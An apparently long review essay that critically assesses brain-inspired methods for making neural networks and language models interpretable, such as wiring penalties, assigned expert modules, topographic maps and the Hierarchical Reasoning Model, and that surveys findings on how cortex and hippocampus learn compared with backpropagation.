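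The gap in the table is the difference between the output of the circuit and that of the whole network, so lower is better:

| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, lines | Connections in circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% |
| L1 and swapping | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% |
| All three | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% |

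The L1 penalty alone accounts for 86% of the total improvement in the gap for circles and 99% for lines. Adding distance and swapping made little difference to the line circuit's faithfulness, but both circuits needed only about a third as many connections. Finding a circuit took 94 seconds with the full method and 95 with the ordinary network.

Even the reduction in connections may not come from distance itself. As Liu and colleagues define the penalty, removing distance leaves only the gap between layers, so including distance raises the penalty on most connections and lowers it on none. A stronger L1 penalty might have removed just as many connections. Nainani also trained only one network of each kind, so the paper's error margins reflect the choice of images, not differences between training runs, which Liu and colleagues had found to be considerable. The experiments don't test whether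 each remaining neuron responds to only one thing, and Nainani warns that squeezing a network into fewer connections might instead make neurons respond to several.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, made a fairer comparison by adjusting the penalties so that the networks they compared did equally well. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and were trained to move through small grids. Distance and swapping both helped separate the network into isolated groups, but their effect shrank as the penalty got stronger. The researchers' explanation is that very sparse networks have to form isolated pathways wherever their neurons are.

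The distance penalty more clearly made groups of connected neurons likely to match groups of neurons that were active together. This effect grew with the strength of the penalty, and swapping had no such effect. So penalizing distance may help a person find parts of a network that work as a unit, at least in networks this small. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also produced modules, using a penalty based on noise in neurons' signals. However, the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task.

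Most of the evidence therefore suggests that sparsity is the main source of the benefit. Gao and colleagues obtained the most detailed circuits in a language model without giving its neurons any positions. Swapping neurons changes only their positions, so it can't by itself make a circuit smaller or a neuron's meaning clearer. Someone who wants a tidy diagram could rearrange the neurons of any sparse network after training without affecting its performance.

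No one appears to have tested brain-inspired modular training on a full language model, although Liu and colleagues suggested it in 2023. The closest experiment is *TopoLM* (2024), which trained a model similar to GPT-2 Small and encouraged neighbouring neurons to respond alike, as a proxy for short wiring. This raised the model's loss from 2.966 to 3.075, which increased its perplexity by about 12%. But the method doesn't penalise the connections themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether shorter wiring would make a language model's circuits easier to trace.

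## Specialised modules and spatial maps

A wiring penalty can split a small network into groups, but researchers then have to find out what each group does. A designer can instead start with a list of abilities, usually based on the human brain, and give each ability its own part of the model.

### Separate networks in the human brain

Functional MRI (fMRI) shows which parts of the brain become more active during a task. The exact positions of these areas differ from person to person, so researchers first run a localiser, an experiment that compares two closely matched activities. For language, people read sentences and strings of made-up words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences make up that person's language network, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies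 in which this network responded when people heard, read or produced sentences, but not when they did arithmetic, reasoned logically, read computer code or thought about other people's mental states.

Brain damage can show whether a task needs a brain area, whereas scans show only that the area is active during the task. People with global aphasia, often after a stroke, have lost almost all their language. Yet Mahowald and colleagues report that people with severe aphasia can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complex social situations. Adults can therefore reason without a working language network, though they may have needed language to learn some of these skills.

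Reasoning also seems to draw on several networks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. The multiple demand network responds to many difficult tasks, including mathematics, logic and code. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe or feel, and a third responds when they predict how physical objects will behave. The evidence the paper cites for them comes mostly from brain scans, so it is less direct than the evidence from aphasia.

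This division is very similar from person to person, but the brain can rearrange it. Some people who lose a hemisphere early in life develop close to normal abilities with the other one. An fMRI measurement pools the activity of many neurons, so it can show that a region specialises in language but not that any single neuron there has one clear meaning.

### Four experts with assigned roles

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) built a similar division into existing language models of up to 3 billion parameters. In its design, MiCRo, every layer has four "experts" called Language, Logic, Social and World. The first three correspond to the brain's language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks. World corresponds to the default mode network, which is active during rest, memory and imagination and helps people follow the events of a long story.

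Each expert began as a copy of a layer's entire transformer block, including its attention, and every layer has four experts. A small network called a router sends each token to one of the four, and can choose a different one at every layer. The model therefore stores about four times as many block weights as the original, but uses about the same number for each token.

Identical copies have no reason to take on these particular roles, so the training assigns them in three stages:

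1. The experts learn from 3,055 worked examples of reasoning. GPT-4o had labelled each phrase with the expert that should handle it, using descriptions of the four brain networks. Each token goes to its assigned expert, whose attention can still use the whole preceding text.
2. The experts stay fixed while the routers learn from the same examples which expert to choose.
3. The whole model learns from 939,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no labels.

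Every stage uses next-token prediction and ordinary backpropagation, so only the division of labour is brain-like.

The experts kept their roles through the third stage, even though nothing in it enforced them. The routers sent arithmetic mostly to Logic and questions about feelings mostly to Social. GPT-5 wrote these test questions from the same network descriptions that GPT-4o had used for its labels, so the result partly shows that the routers had learned their labels. A more independent test used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for other purposes. The more a sentence concerned someone's mental state, the more likely the router was to choose Social, with a correlation of 0.7. The routers mostly chose Language in early layers and sent tokens to the other experts in later ones. The labels did not impose this order, since they were the same for every layer.

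Ablation showed that the experts affect the model's answers. Removing Logic sharply reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing Social raised it slightly. Removing Language hurt performance on almost every test. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several. AlKhamissi and colleagues could also steer a model by keeping only Language and one other expert. With Social switched off, its replies became more analytical and less sympathetic. The evidence for steering is a few sample replies, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

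Two kinds of baseline learned from the same amount of the same data. The dense baseline has no experts. The mixture of blocks has the same four copies and routers as MiCRo, but no assigned roles. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (Minerva), exam questions (MMLU) and mixed reasoning problems (BBH):

| Model | GSM8K | Minerva | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
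| Llama 1B, dense | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama 1B, mixture of blocks | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 1B, MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3B, dense | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3B, mixture of blocks | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3B, MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

Assigning roles to the experts in a four-expert model seems to help, at least on mathematics. But judging whether interpretability reduces performance requires a comparison with the dense model, and there the abstract's claim that MiCRo "outperforms or matches comparable baselines" is generous. At 3 billion parameters, the dense model did better on all four tests, by about 3 points on MMLU and 2 on BBH, despite storing far fewer weights. At 1 billion the two were close, and after further training on human preferences MiCRo moved slightly ahead, averaging 26.8% against 25.4%. AlKhamissi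 and colleagues also report higher scores when they remove the least useful expert, but for MMLU and BBH they chose which expert to remove by looking at the results, which can only raise the score.

### Topic or computation

The label "Logic" accurately describes when MiCRo's Logic expert is active, but it does not explain how the model multiplies 12 by 7. By contrast, a person can follow and check the short sequence of steps in the circuit that closes quotation marks, described at the start. Each of MiCRo's experts is as large as the original stack of transformer blocks, and AlKhamissi and colleagues did not examine the neurons inside them. An engineer can use the labels to choose which quarter of the model to search, but the search is otherwise as hard as before.

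The label may describe the subject of a phrase rather than a type of reasoning. GPT-4o assigned each phrase after reading it, and a phrase's subject is much easier to recognise than the computation a model needs to produce it. The ablations don't settle this, because removing Logic would lower accuracy in mathematics whether it did the arithmetic or mainly held the vocabulary and layout of mathematical text.

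The boundaries also depend heavily on the designers, who put a set of physics problems under Logic in the training data and a collection of everyday physical puzzles under World. According to Han and colleagues, physical reasoning in people has its own network. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest adding a physics expert.

The neuroscientists' localisers only partly matched the labels of MiCRo's experts. For each localiser, the test found the 10% of units that responded most selectively and counted how many belonged to each expert. The multiple demand localiser picked out Logic. The language localiser selected more units from Language in early layers, but more from World in later ones. The theory of mind localiser was less successful at finding Social, possibly because it had only 10 pairs of examples, compared with 240 for language.

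A better test would separate topic from computation. One set of prompts could include a multiplication in a story about a family quarrel, and another could contain biographies of mathematicians that require no calculation. If the router sent the digits in the story to the Logic expert, and removing that expert made the answer wrong, the label would describe something the expert computes. If the router sent the biographies there instead, "mathematical text" would be a better name.

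### Units on a sheet

Neurons with similar specialisms also tend to sit close together in the brain. Brain scans show patches of cortex that respond more to verbs and others that respond more to nouns. *TopoLM* tests whether one simple rule, the smoothness penalty described earlier as a stand-in for short wiring, could produce such patches in a language model.

Each attention and feed-forward step in the model has 784 output units, which the researchers placed on a square sheet of 28 by 28. They shuffled the positions separately for each layer, since the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by passing the same pattern from layer to layer. For small neighbourhoods on the sheet, the penalty for a layer is

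½ · (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists the correlation between the activities of each pair of units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. The penalty is 0 when the two lists are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated.

In a row of three evenly spaced units, the inverse distance is 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0.5 for the two ends. If the activities of each neighbouring pair have a correlation of 0.8 and those of the ends 0.2, these correlations are perfectly correlated with the inverse distances, and the penalty is zero. If the middle and right units then swap places, the activity correlations become 0.2 for the left pair, 0.8 for the right pair and 0.8 for the ends. Their correlation with the inverse distances falls to −0.5, and the penalty rises to 0.75. Gradient descent can't swap the units back because their positions are fixed, so it has to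 change what they respond to until neighbours are more alike.

After training on ordinary text, the model had patches for verbs and nouns, which the researchers measured with Moran's I. This score is near 1 when neighbouring units have similar preferences, and near 0 when preferences are scattered at random:

| | Each unit separately | After blurring, as in fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the penalty | 0.11 | 0.60 |
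| *TopoLM* | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Human cortex | | 0.96 |

The penalty clearly produced clustering. But blurring, which imitates how a scan pools many neurons, produces a good deal of clustering by itself, so the unblurred figures are a better guide to the model. In the map, the clustering of verbs and nouns was 0.80 for concrete words but only 0.23 for abstract words, in line with an earlier brain study. The model without the penalty showed no such difference. The human language network responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, but the model's language units did not.

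*TopoLM* says the resemblance comes at "virtually no cost" to performance. After extra training on each task, the model scored slightly higher than its control on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (0.68 against 0.65). It scored lower on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones (0.71 against 0.76). The lower BLiMP score and the 12% higher perplexity mentioned earlier are together a noticeable loss in the skill the model was trained for.

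EPFL's *A new AI language model that mimics the organization of the brain* (2025), an announcement from the university where much of the work took place, suggests that clusters make a model easier to understand because researchers can look at meaningful groups of units instead of analysing each one. This is plausible for a first overview, because a few samples from each cluster give a fair idea of the whole sheet if neighbouring units respond alike. However, the researchers found the clusters by comparing verbs with nouns, so they already knew what to look for. A unit that prefers verbs may also respond to football or French. The researchers also did not switch off a verb cluster to test whether the model became worse specifically at verbs.

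A smooth map can lack meaningful patches. *Topoformer* (2025) describes language models that develop maps because their attention uses only local connections on a sheet. In the tests in *TopoLM*, one such model scored 0.66 for the clustering of verb and noun preferences, compared with TopoLM's 0.48. But only about 11% of the Topoformer model's units had a statistically significant preference for either, and the researchers found no real verb or noun patches. The score can be high without them because it measures whether neighbouring units have similar preferences, even if those preferences are too weak to be meaningful. The Topoformer model had learned from much less text than TopoLM, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

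### Specialisation that nobody imposed

Ordinary language models may already divide their work along similar lines. Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, none with built-in modules. They used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

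To find the neurons behind each task, they estimated what would happen to the answer if one neuron's activity changed from its value on one prompt to its value on the other:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × (effect of a small change in activity on the answer)

A neuron with an activity of 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and an effect of 0.1 per unit of activity, gets a score of (2 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron whose activity differs just as much between the two words but has no effect on the verb gets a score of zero. The method is fast because backpropagation computes the effects of all neurons at once, but it assumes that a large change in activity has the same effect per unit as a small one.

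For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, and measured overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons they share divided by the number that either uses. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The smallest model has 1.3 million feed-forward neurons, so each task's set contains 1,311. At these averages, two tasks in the same domain would share about 300 neurons, and two in different domains about 76. Two random sets would share one or two. Tasks in different domains therefore share far fewer neurons than if all tasks used the same ones, but far more than if their sets were unrelated.

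Han and colleagues then tested the neurons directly. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, gave them the activity they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not:

| Source of the neurons | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains |
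|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall average slightly overstates the effect. Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, so it accounts for about two thirds of all same-domain pairs, and many of these pairs are similar tasks, such as adding two numbers and adding three. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the same-domain drop to about 19 points, which is still about eight times the drop in other domains. The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

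Inserting the alternative activity also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas a stroke is more like setting activity to zero. When Han and colleagues set the activity to zero in one of the models, the drop within formal reasoning was 6.2 points instead of 32.9, and within physical reasoning 3.7 instead of 14.9. The drops in other domains were under 1 point. So the specialisation remained, but the model could do most of each task without these neurons, while people with global aphasia lose nearly all their language.

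The domains become less distinct as more neurons are included. Overlap within a domain was 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. This is consistent with a few highly specialised neurons among a large population that serves several domains.

The researchers considered whether the wording of the tasks could explain the pattern. Clustering the tasks by neuron overlap alone produced groups that closely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clustering them by how similar their prompts were in wording or meaning scored 0.39 at best. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts could explain, although the best measure of sentence meaning accounted for much of the effect.

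Another control repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the rest but showed little sign of separating the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer division appears only in models that can solve the reasoning problems. GPT-2 is a rather weak control, though. Its smallest version has about 37,000 feed-forward neurons, so the top 0.1% is only about 37, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy.

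None of these controls accounts for the type of answer. The method scores neurons at the last token before the answer, where many of them may help to produce a particular kind of word. The arithmetic tasks all end in numbers, and the three emotion tasks end in emotions, so some of the overlap could come from the type of answer rather than the reasoning. Yes-or-no tasks from all four domains would help to separate the two.

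The comparison with the brain is also indirect. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by what is known about each brain network, but they note that nobody has scanned people's brains during many of these tasks. They suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because these models developed it without any pressure to save energy. The models may instead have learned it from human writing, where sums, arguments about motives and descriptions of falling objects tend to appear in different places and use different words.

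Whatever its origin, this specialisation weakens one argument for imposing modules, that ordinary models have no comparable organisation. MiCRo adds a known location for each specialisation. In an ordinary model, the specialised neurons are scattered among others, mostly in the same middle and late layers, and researchers have to search for them task by task. In MiCRo, an engineer can switch off an entire expert without searching, if its label is accurate.

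### Experts and prototypes without a brain model

Many large language models use a mixture of experts, which lets them store many more weights efficiently because each token uses only a few of the feed-forward blocks. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares this to the brain's specialised regions. The comparison fits the idea of activating some parts and not others, but the router learns whatever division helps to predict text, and that division need not follow boundaries a person would recognise.

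Even deliberate training can fail to produce such boundaries. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied their three training stages to a standard mixture of experts, in which the experts share one attention mechanism. The experts developed the intended roles in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but not in the 3-billion-parameter version or in another model with 1.7 billion parameters. Giving each expert its own copy of the attention mechanism solved the problem in the models they tried. They don't establish why, but shared attention mixes information from all topics before the experts receive it, which may make them less likely to specialise by topic.

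*Prototype Transformer*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, examines specialisation on a smaller scale. It replaces attention with learned vectors called prototypes. Each prototype gathers information from the text so far and passes it on. Some do this over short stretches of text and others over long ones. The computation required grows in proportion to the length of the text, as in linear attention. Some prototypes came to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman", and changing a prototype can change the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

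Researchers name the prototypes after training, whereas MiCRo's designers choose the names first and train the parts to fit them. A channel for "woman" is also much more specific than an expert for all social reasoning, so it could explain more about a particular prediction. But as with Dragon Hatchling's currency synapse, a few clear examples don't show what share of the prototypes can be named accurately, or how much of the model's behaviour those prototypes control.

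### A two-speed model and what made it work

A model can also get credit for a brain-like module that contributes little. The clearest case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient presented in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the coloured grids of ARC-AGI, but it isn't a language model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based it on the idea that higher areas of cortex work slowly and guide faster, lower ones. The model has two modules, each a small transformer with its own state. The fast module updates its state several times, using the puzzle x and the slow module's current state. Then the slow module updates once:

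fast, repeated: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

slow, once per cycle: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

After a few cycles, the model produces an answer from z_H. An outer loop can then run another round, starting from the current states. This repeats until a learned signal stops the process or it reaches a fixed limit.

In this account, the slow module plans and the fast one works out details. Each update of the slow module gives the fast one a new problem to solve, which should prevent the computation from stopping too early. The training is also meant to be more biologically plausible, because errors pass back only through the last update of each module. Within that update, however, it uses ordinary backpropagation.

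HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high, after training on about 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues also found a resemblance to mouse cortex, using the participation ratio:

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance of a module's activity in direction i. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.7. In the trained HRM the ratio was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, so the slow module used about three times as many dimensions. In mice, higher areas exceed lower ones by a factor of about 2.25. An untrained copy of HRM showed no difference between its modules. Wang and colleagues call this a possible explanation for the model's success, while noting that the evidence is only a correlation.

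ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then analysed HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, so its ability was real. But when an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two modules, with everything else unchanged and no tuning, it scored within about 5 points of HRM. The two scored the same with a single pass of the outer loop. HRM does more computation per pass, which might explain part of the gap.

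Other components mattered more:

- Going from one pass of the outer loop to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.
- Training on just the example pairs from the 400 test puzzles, without 560 other puzzles, still gave 31%, compared with 41% for the full set. The model was mostly learning those particular puzzles, not a general skill of solving new ones.
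- Rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles were essential, but 300 copies of each worked nearly as well as the original 1,000.

The original comparison couldn't have revealed this because Wang and colleagues replaced an ordinary transformer with the two-speed design and added the learned stopping signal at the same time. They reported that the score more than doubled. They also list repeated feedback among the features they took from the brain, so the ablations are evidence against the two speeds but not against every feature with a biological precedent. But the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that repeats one block, already had the same kind of loop, so an engineer would not have needed neuroscience to find it.

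Later models support this interpretation. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, applied repeatedly, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes most of HRM's gains to repetition instead of hierarchy. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model relies on some of the same aids as HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 points, and that accuracy fell to zero when the puzzle identifier was blank or random.

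The two modules do not have fixed roles either. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) froze or replaced each module's state at different stages. In Sudoku, the slow module holds the developing solution. Freezing it early reduced accuracy by 9 points, while freezing the fast module had almost no effect. In mazes, the fast module holds the route while the model works on it. Replacing its state with one from another maze at the fifth of the 16 rounds or later destroyed 43–56% of the valid paths, but doing the same to the slow module had little effect until the final answer. The names "planner" and "worker" may describe the designers' intentions, but a researcher who relied on them would look for the maze route in the wrong module.

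Information inside the modules is hard to interpret, even though it is easy to find. Simple classifiers could read facts such as whether a Sudoku rule was broken from the slow module's state with about 90% accuracy. But Rodrigues and Kang found that removing the directions of activity the classifiers used harmed the model's performance no more than removing random ones. A sparse autoencoder did not isolate the important parts either, since switching off its 50 highest-ranked features did no more damage than switching off 50 random ones.

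## How learning in cortex differs from training a language model

Most of the networks with brain-like structures described so far learned by backpropagation, so they are poor evidence about how cortex learns. Neuroscientists can study this more directly by imaging synapses and dendrites while an animal practises a task.

### Two rules in one neuron

A pyramidal neuron has two sets of dendrites. Basal dendrites branch near the cell body, while the apical dendrite runs towards the surface of the brain and ends in a cluster of branches called the tuft. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tested whether synapses on both sets follow the same rule. They tracked single synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. The mice practised for two weeks, according to PsyPost's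 *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*. One fluorescent sensor detected glutamate, the chemical that active synapses release, and another detected calcium in the receiving neuron.

Basal synapses tended to strengthen when they were active as the neuron spiked, and apical synapses when they were active together with their neighbours on the dendrite. Blocking the neurons' spikes reduced strengthening in basal synapses but not in apical ones.

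The basal result fits the Hebbian rule. The apical result doesn't, because those synapses strengthened even when the receiving neuron was silent. Together, the two results are hard to reconcile with any theory that applies one formula to all of a neuron's inputs. Spikes travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, but *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation* describes how they often shrink or fail on the way to the far end of the apical dendrite, and how the same stretch of dendrite can receive them on one trial and not on another. Synapses there therefore receive an unreliable signal of the neuron's activity, which may explain why they follow a different rule.

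In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama says the discovery "fundamentally changes" the understanding of credit assignment, which seems too strong. The experiment shows which patterns of activity predict that a synapse will strengthen, but not whether those synapses had to change for the movement to improve. *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning*, which also used a glutamate sensor in the same type of neuron, cautions that the sensor doesn't measure how strongly a synapse drives the cell.

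The division between dendrites appears in auditory cortex as well as motor cortex. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound and then recorded from auditory cortex. The tufts, but not the basal dendrites, responded more strongly to the sound than before.

### A different signal for each neuron

It is harder to find out whether cortical neurons receive individual error signals, because experimenters don't normally know how each neuron contributes to behaviour. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by assigning those contributions themselves. In each of six mice, they chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and divided them at random into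 two equal groups. Activity in one group (P+) rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, while activity in the other (P−) rotated it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. Over 14 days the mice improved, mainly because their P− neurons became less active.

The researchers then compared the size of each calcium signal in the upper part of the apical dendrite with its size near the cell body. If the dendritic signal is usually 0.8 times as large, a signal of 10 near the cell body should come with one of 8 in the dendrite. A dendritic signal of 9 would mean that the dendrite had amplified the signal by 1.

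In P+ neurons, the dendrites amplified signals more while the pattern was approaching the target than while it was moving away, and in P− neurons they did the opposite. A single signal broadcast to the whole network would have affected both groups alike. The reversal appeared in all six mice, and it remained when the analysis included only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods.

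This is strong evidence that cortical neurons can receive signals suited to their own role in a task. It favours rules that give each neuron its own error, including feedback alignment and predictive coding, over three-factor rules that broadcast one number to every neuron. But the signal isn't quite the one backpropagation would send, because it followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. Backpropagation would reduce a P− neuron's activity whenever the pattern was short of the target. In the mice, P− dendrites amplified their signals when the error was growing, so a rule that strengthened synapses on amplified dendrites would make these neurons more active just when their activity was hurting performance.

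The signals may therefore help control the pattern from moment to moment rather than drive learning, and Francioni and colleagues leave that possibility open. They also don't know whether the signals come from higher areas, neuromodulators or nearby cells. The signals aren't very informative either. A classifier using a whole population of dendrites was 57% accurate at predicting whether a trial was about to succeed, when guessing would be 50% accurate.

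The researchers tested whether learning depends on the dendrites by using light to activate inhibitory cells in the top layer of cortex. The neuron-specific signals disappeared and learning was poor. However, the treatment also made the pyramidal neurons less active in general, which could have impaired learning by itself.

Other changes in dendrites look less specific. In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, Benezra, Patel and colleagues trained mice to tell apart two directions of whisker movement, only one of which led to a reward. The tufts became more selective for both directions equally. The brain-computer experiment measured something else, so the two results don't conflict, but this one suggests that much of what changes in dendrites during learning is not an error signal.

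### Learning in a single lap

The hippocampus lies outside the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, so its learning rules may not apply to the neocortex, but researchers understand one of them unusually well. In its CA1 region, place cells are active when an animal is at a particular spot. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that silent neurons became place cells abruptly. On average, a neuron's place field (the spot where it responds) appeared after about 23 laps, and the neuron had been active there on only about one of those laps.

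A plateau potential, a long-lasting voltage signal in the neuron's dendrites, strengthens synapses that were active within a few seconds of it, which is why researchers call the process behavioural-timescale plasticity. Since the window is a length of time, the size of the resulting place field depends on how fast the animal was running. With a two-second window, the field would be about 20 centimetres wide for a mouse running at 10 centimetres a second, and about 60 centimetres wide at 30 centimetres a second.

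According to *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*, input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex produces the plateaus, and a plateau changes only synapses that were recently active. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* that an outside signal can determine what a cell learns. They used light to activate single CA1 cells whenever a mouse reached a chosen place in a virtual environment, and the cells went on responding to that place.

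The plain Hebbian rule can't easily explain this. In traditional experiments, two neurons have to be active within tens of milliseconds of each other, usually many times. Here one event is enough, and *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* adds that the input may come before or after the plateau. A three-factor rule explains this better. In *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, Cone and Shouval (2021) give each synapse two traces of its recent activity, one for strengthening and one for weakening. The traces persist for seconds, and the plateau converts them into a lasting change. In this model the third factor, the plateau, reaches one neuron at a time, so it could assign credit more precisely than a broadcast chemical, but nothing so far indicates that plateaus carry the gradient of an error.

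The rule is also a rare case in which a learning event determines what a neuron responds to. Someone who knew where an animal was when a CA1 cell had its plateau potential could predict what the cell would come to represent. A similar rule in a language model would tie a neuron to whatever text the model was processing at the time, but a sentence usually contains several concepts.

### Does cortex approximate backpropagation?

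In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues argue that cortex might learn by something like backpropagation, even though its feedback connections are unlikely to carry errors in the exact form backpropagation requires. They propose that feedback changes the activity of neurons, and that synapses learn from the difference between activity with and without feedback. Equilibrium propagation works on the same principle.

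The proposal is attractive because cortex has plenty of feedback connections and because engineers have not found a way to train large networks that departs far from the gradient. Al Mubasher and Awad conclude from their survey that the largest successes all use gradients or methods closely derived from them. This engineering record is only indirect evidence about the brain, because current computer chips suit backpropagation better than they suit local rules.

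The proposal is harder to defend when a neuron's activity affects others that feed back to it, because one synapse can then influence the output much later and by many routes. Liu (2024) explains in *Deep learning frameworks for modeling how neural circuits learn* that the exact gradient then depends on the activity of distant neurons, which the synapse has no access to. Liu's own rule uses chemical signals specific to each cell type to pass credit across one extra connection. In simulations, it followed the gradient more closely than an earlier rule without these signals. Liu also found that biologically plausible rules tended to reach solutions that generalise worse than those from exact gradients.

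In backpropagation, weights change first and activity changes as a result. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, propose that in cortex, feedback first moves activity to a state that fits the outcome, and the weights then change to make this state easier to reach next time. They call this prospective configuration. It happens in ordinary predictive coding networks if the target is held in place until the activity settles.

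In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose one hidden neuron links the sight of the river to both expectations, all three weights are 1, and the river input has an activity of 1. The bear's expectations are then both 1, but the outcomes are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

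Backpropagation with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers two weights to 0.9, the one into the hidden neuron and the one from that neuron to sound. The expectation of sound falls to 0.81, but the expectation of smell also falls, to 0.9, although it was correct. In predictive coding, the hidden activity first settles at 0.67. This is too low to predict the smell, which creates a second error, so learning strengthens the connection to smell while it weakens the other two. With a learning rate that also brings sound down to 0.81, smell falls only to 0.97.

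In simulations by Song and colleagues, networks of this kind learned faster from one example at a time and forgot less when two tasks alternated. Most of the networks were small, and the advantage may not hold on larger problems, since fixing the output at its target did worse than most nudging methods on the smaller version of ImageNet.

Song and colleagues also reproduced results from earlier experiments on people and animals. In one, people moved a stick towards a target while a disturbance pushed it one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. When the push previously paired with blue later appeared on a red background, it changed how people moved on the next blue trial. In the simulation, a hidden neuron represents the blue context. Under backpropagation, this neuron stays silent on a red background, so its outgoing connections can't change, because a weight changes in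 proportion to the activity feeding into it. Under prospective configuration, the push paired with blue activates the neuron before the weights change, so these connections can change.

However, the backpropagation network in this comparison had a handicap, because its activity depended only on the colour of the background. A recurrent network trained with backpropagation on many such tasks could use the push to infer the context without changing any weights, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. The experiment is good evidence that people infer the context, but weaker evidence about the rule that changes their synapses.

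The two proposals may differ mainly in degree. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model in which the influence of errors on activity is adjustable. A weak influence gives something close to backpropagation, while a strong one moves neurons towards target activities before they learn. Researchers could try to measure the strength of this influence by recording the same neurons just after feedback and again when the stimulus next appears. If Song and colleagues are right, activity just after feedback should already resemble the later response. Francioni and colleagues consider the dendritic signals in the brain-computer task compatible with a target-based method as well, so those signals don't distinguish between the two proposals.

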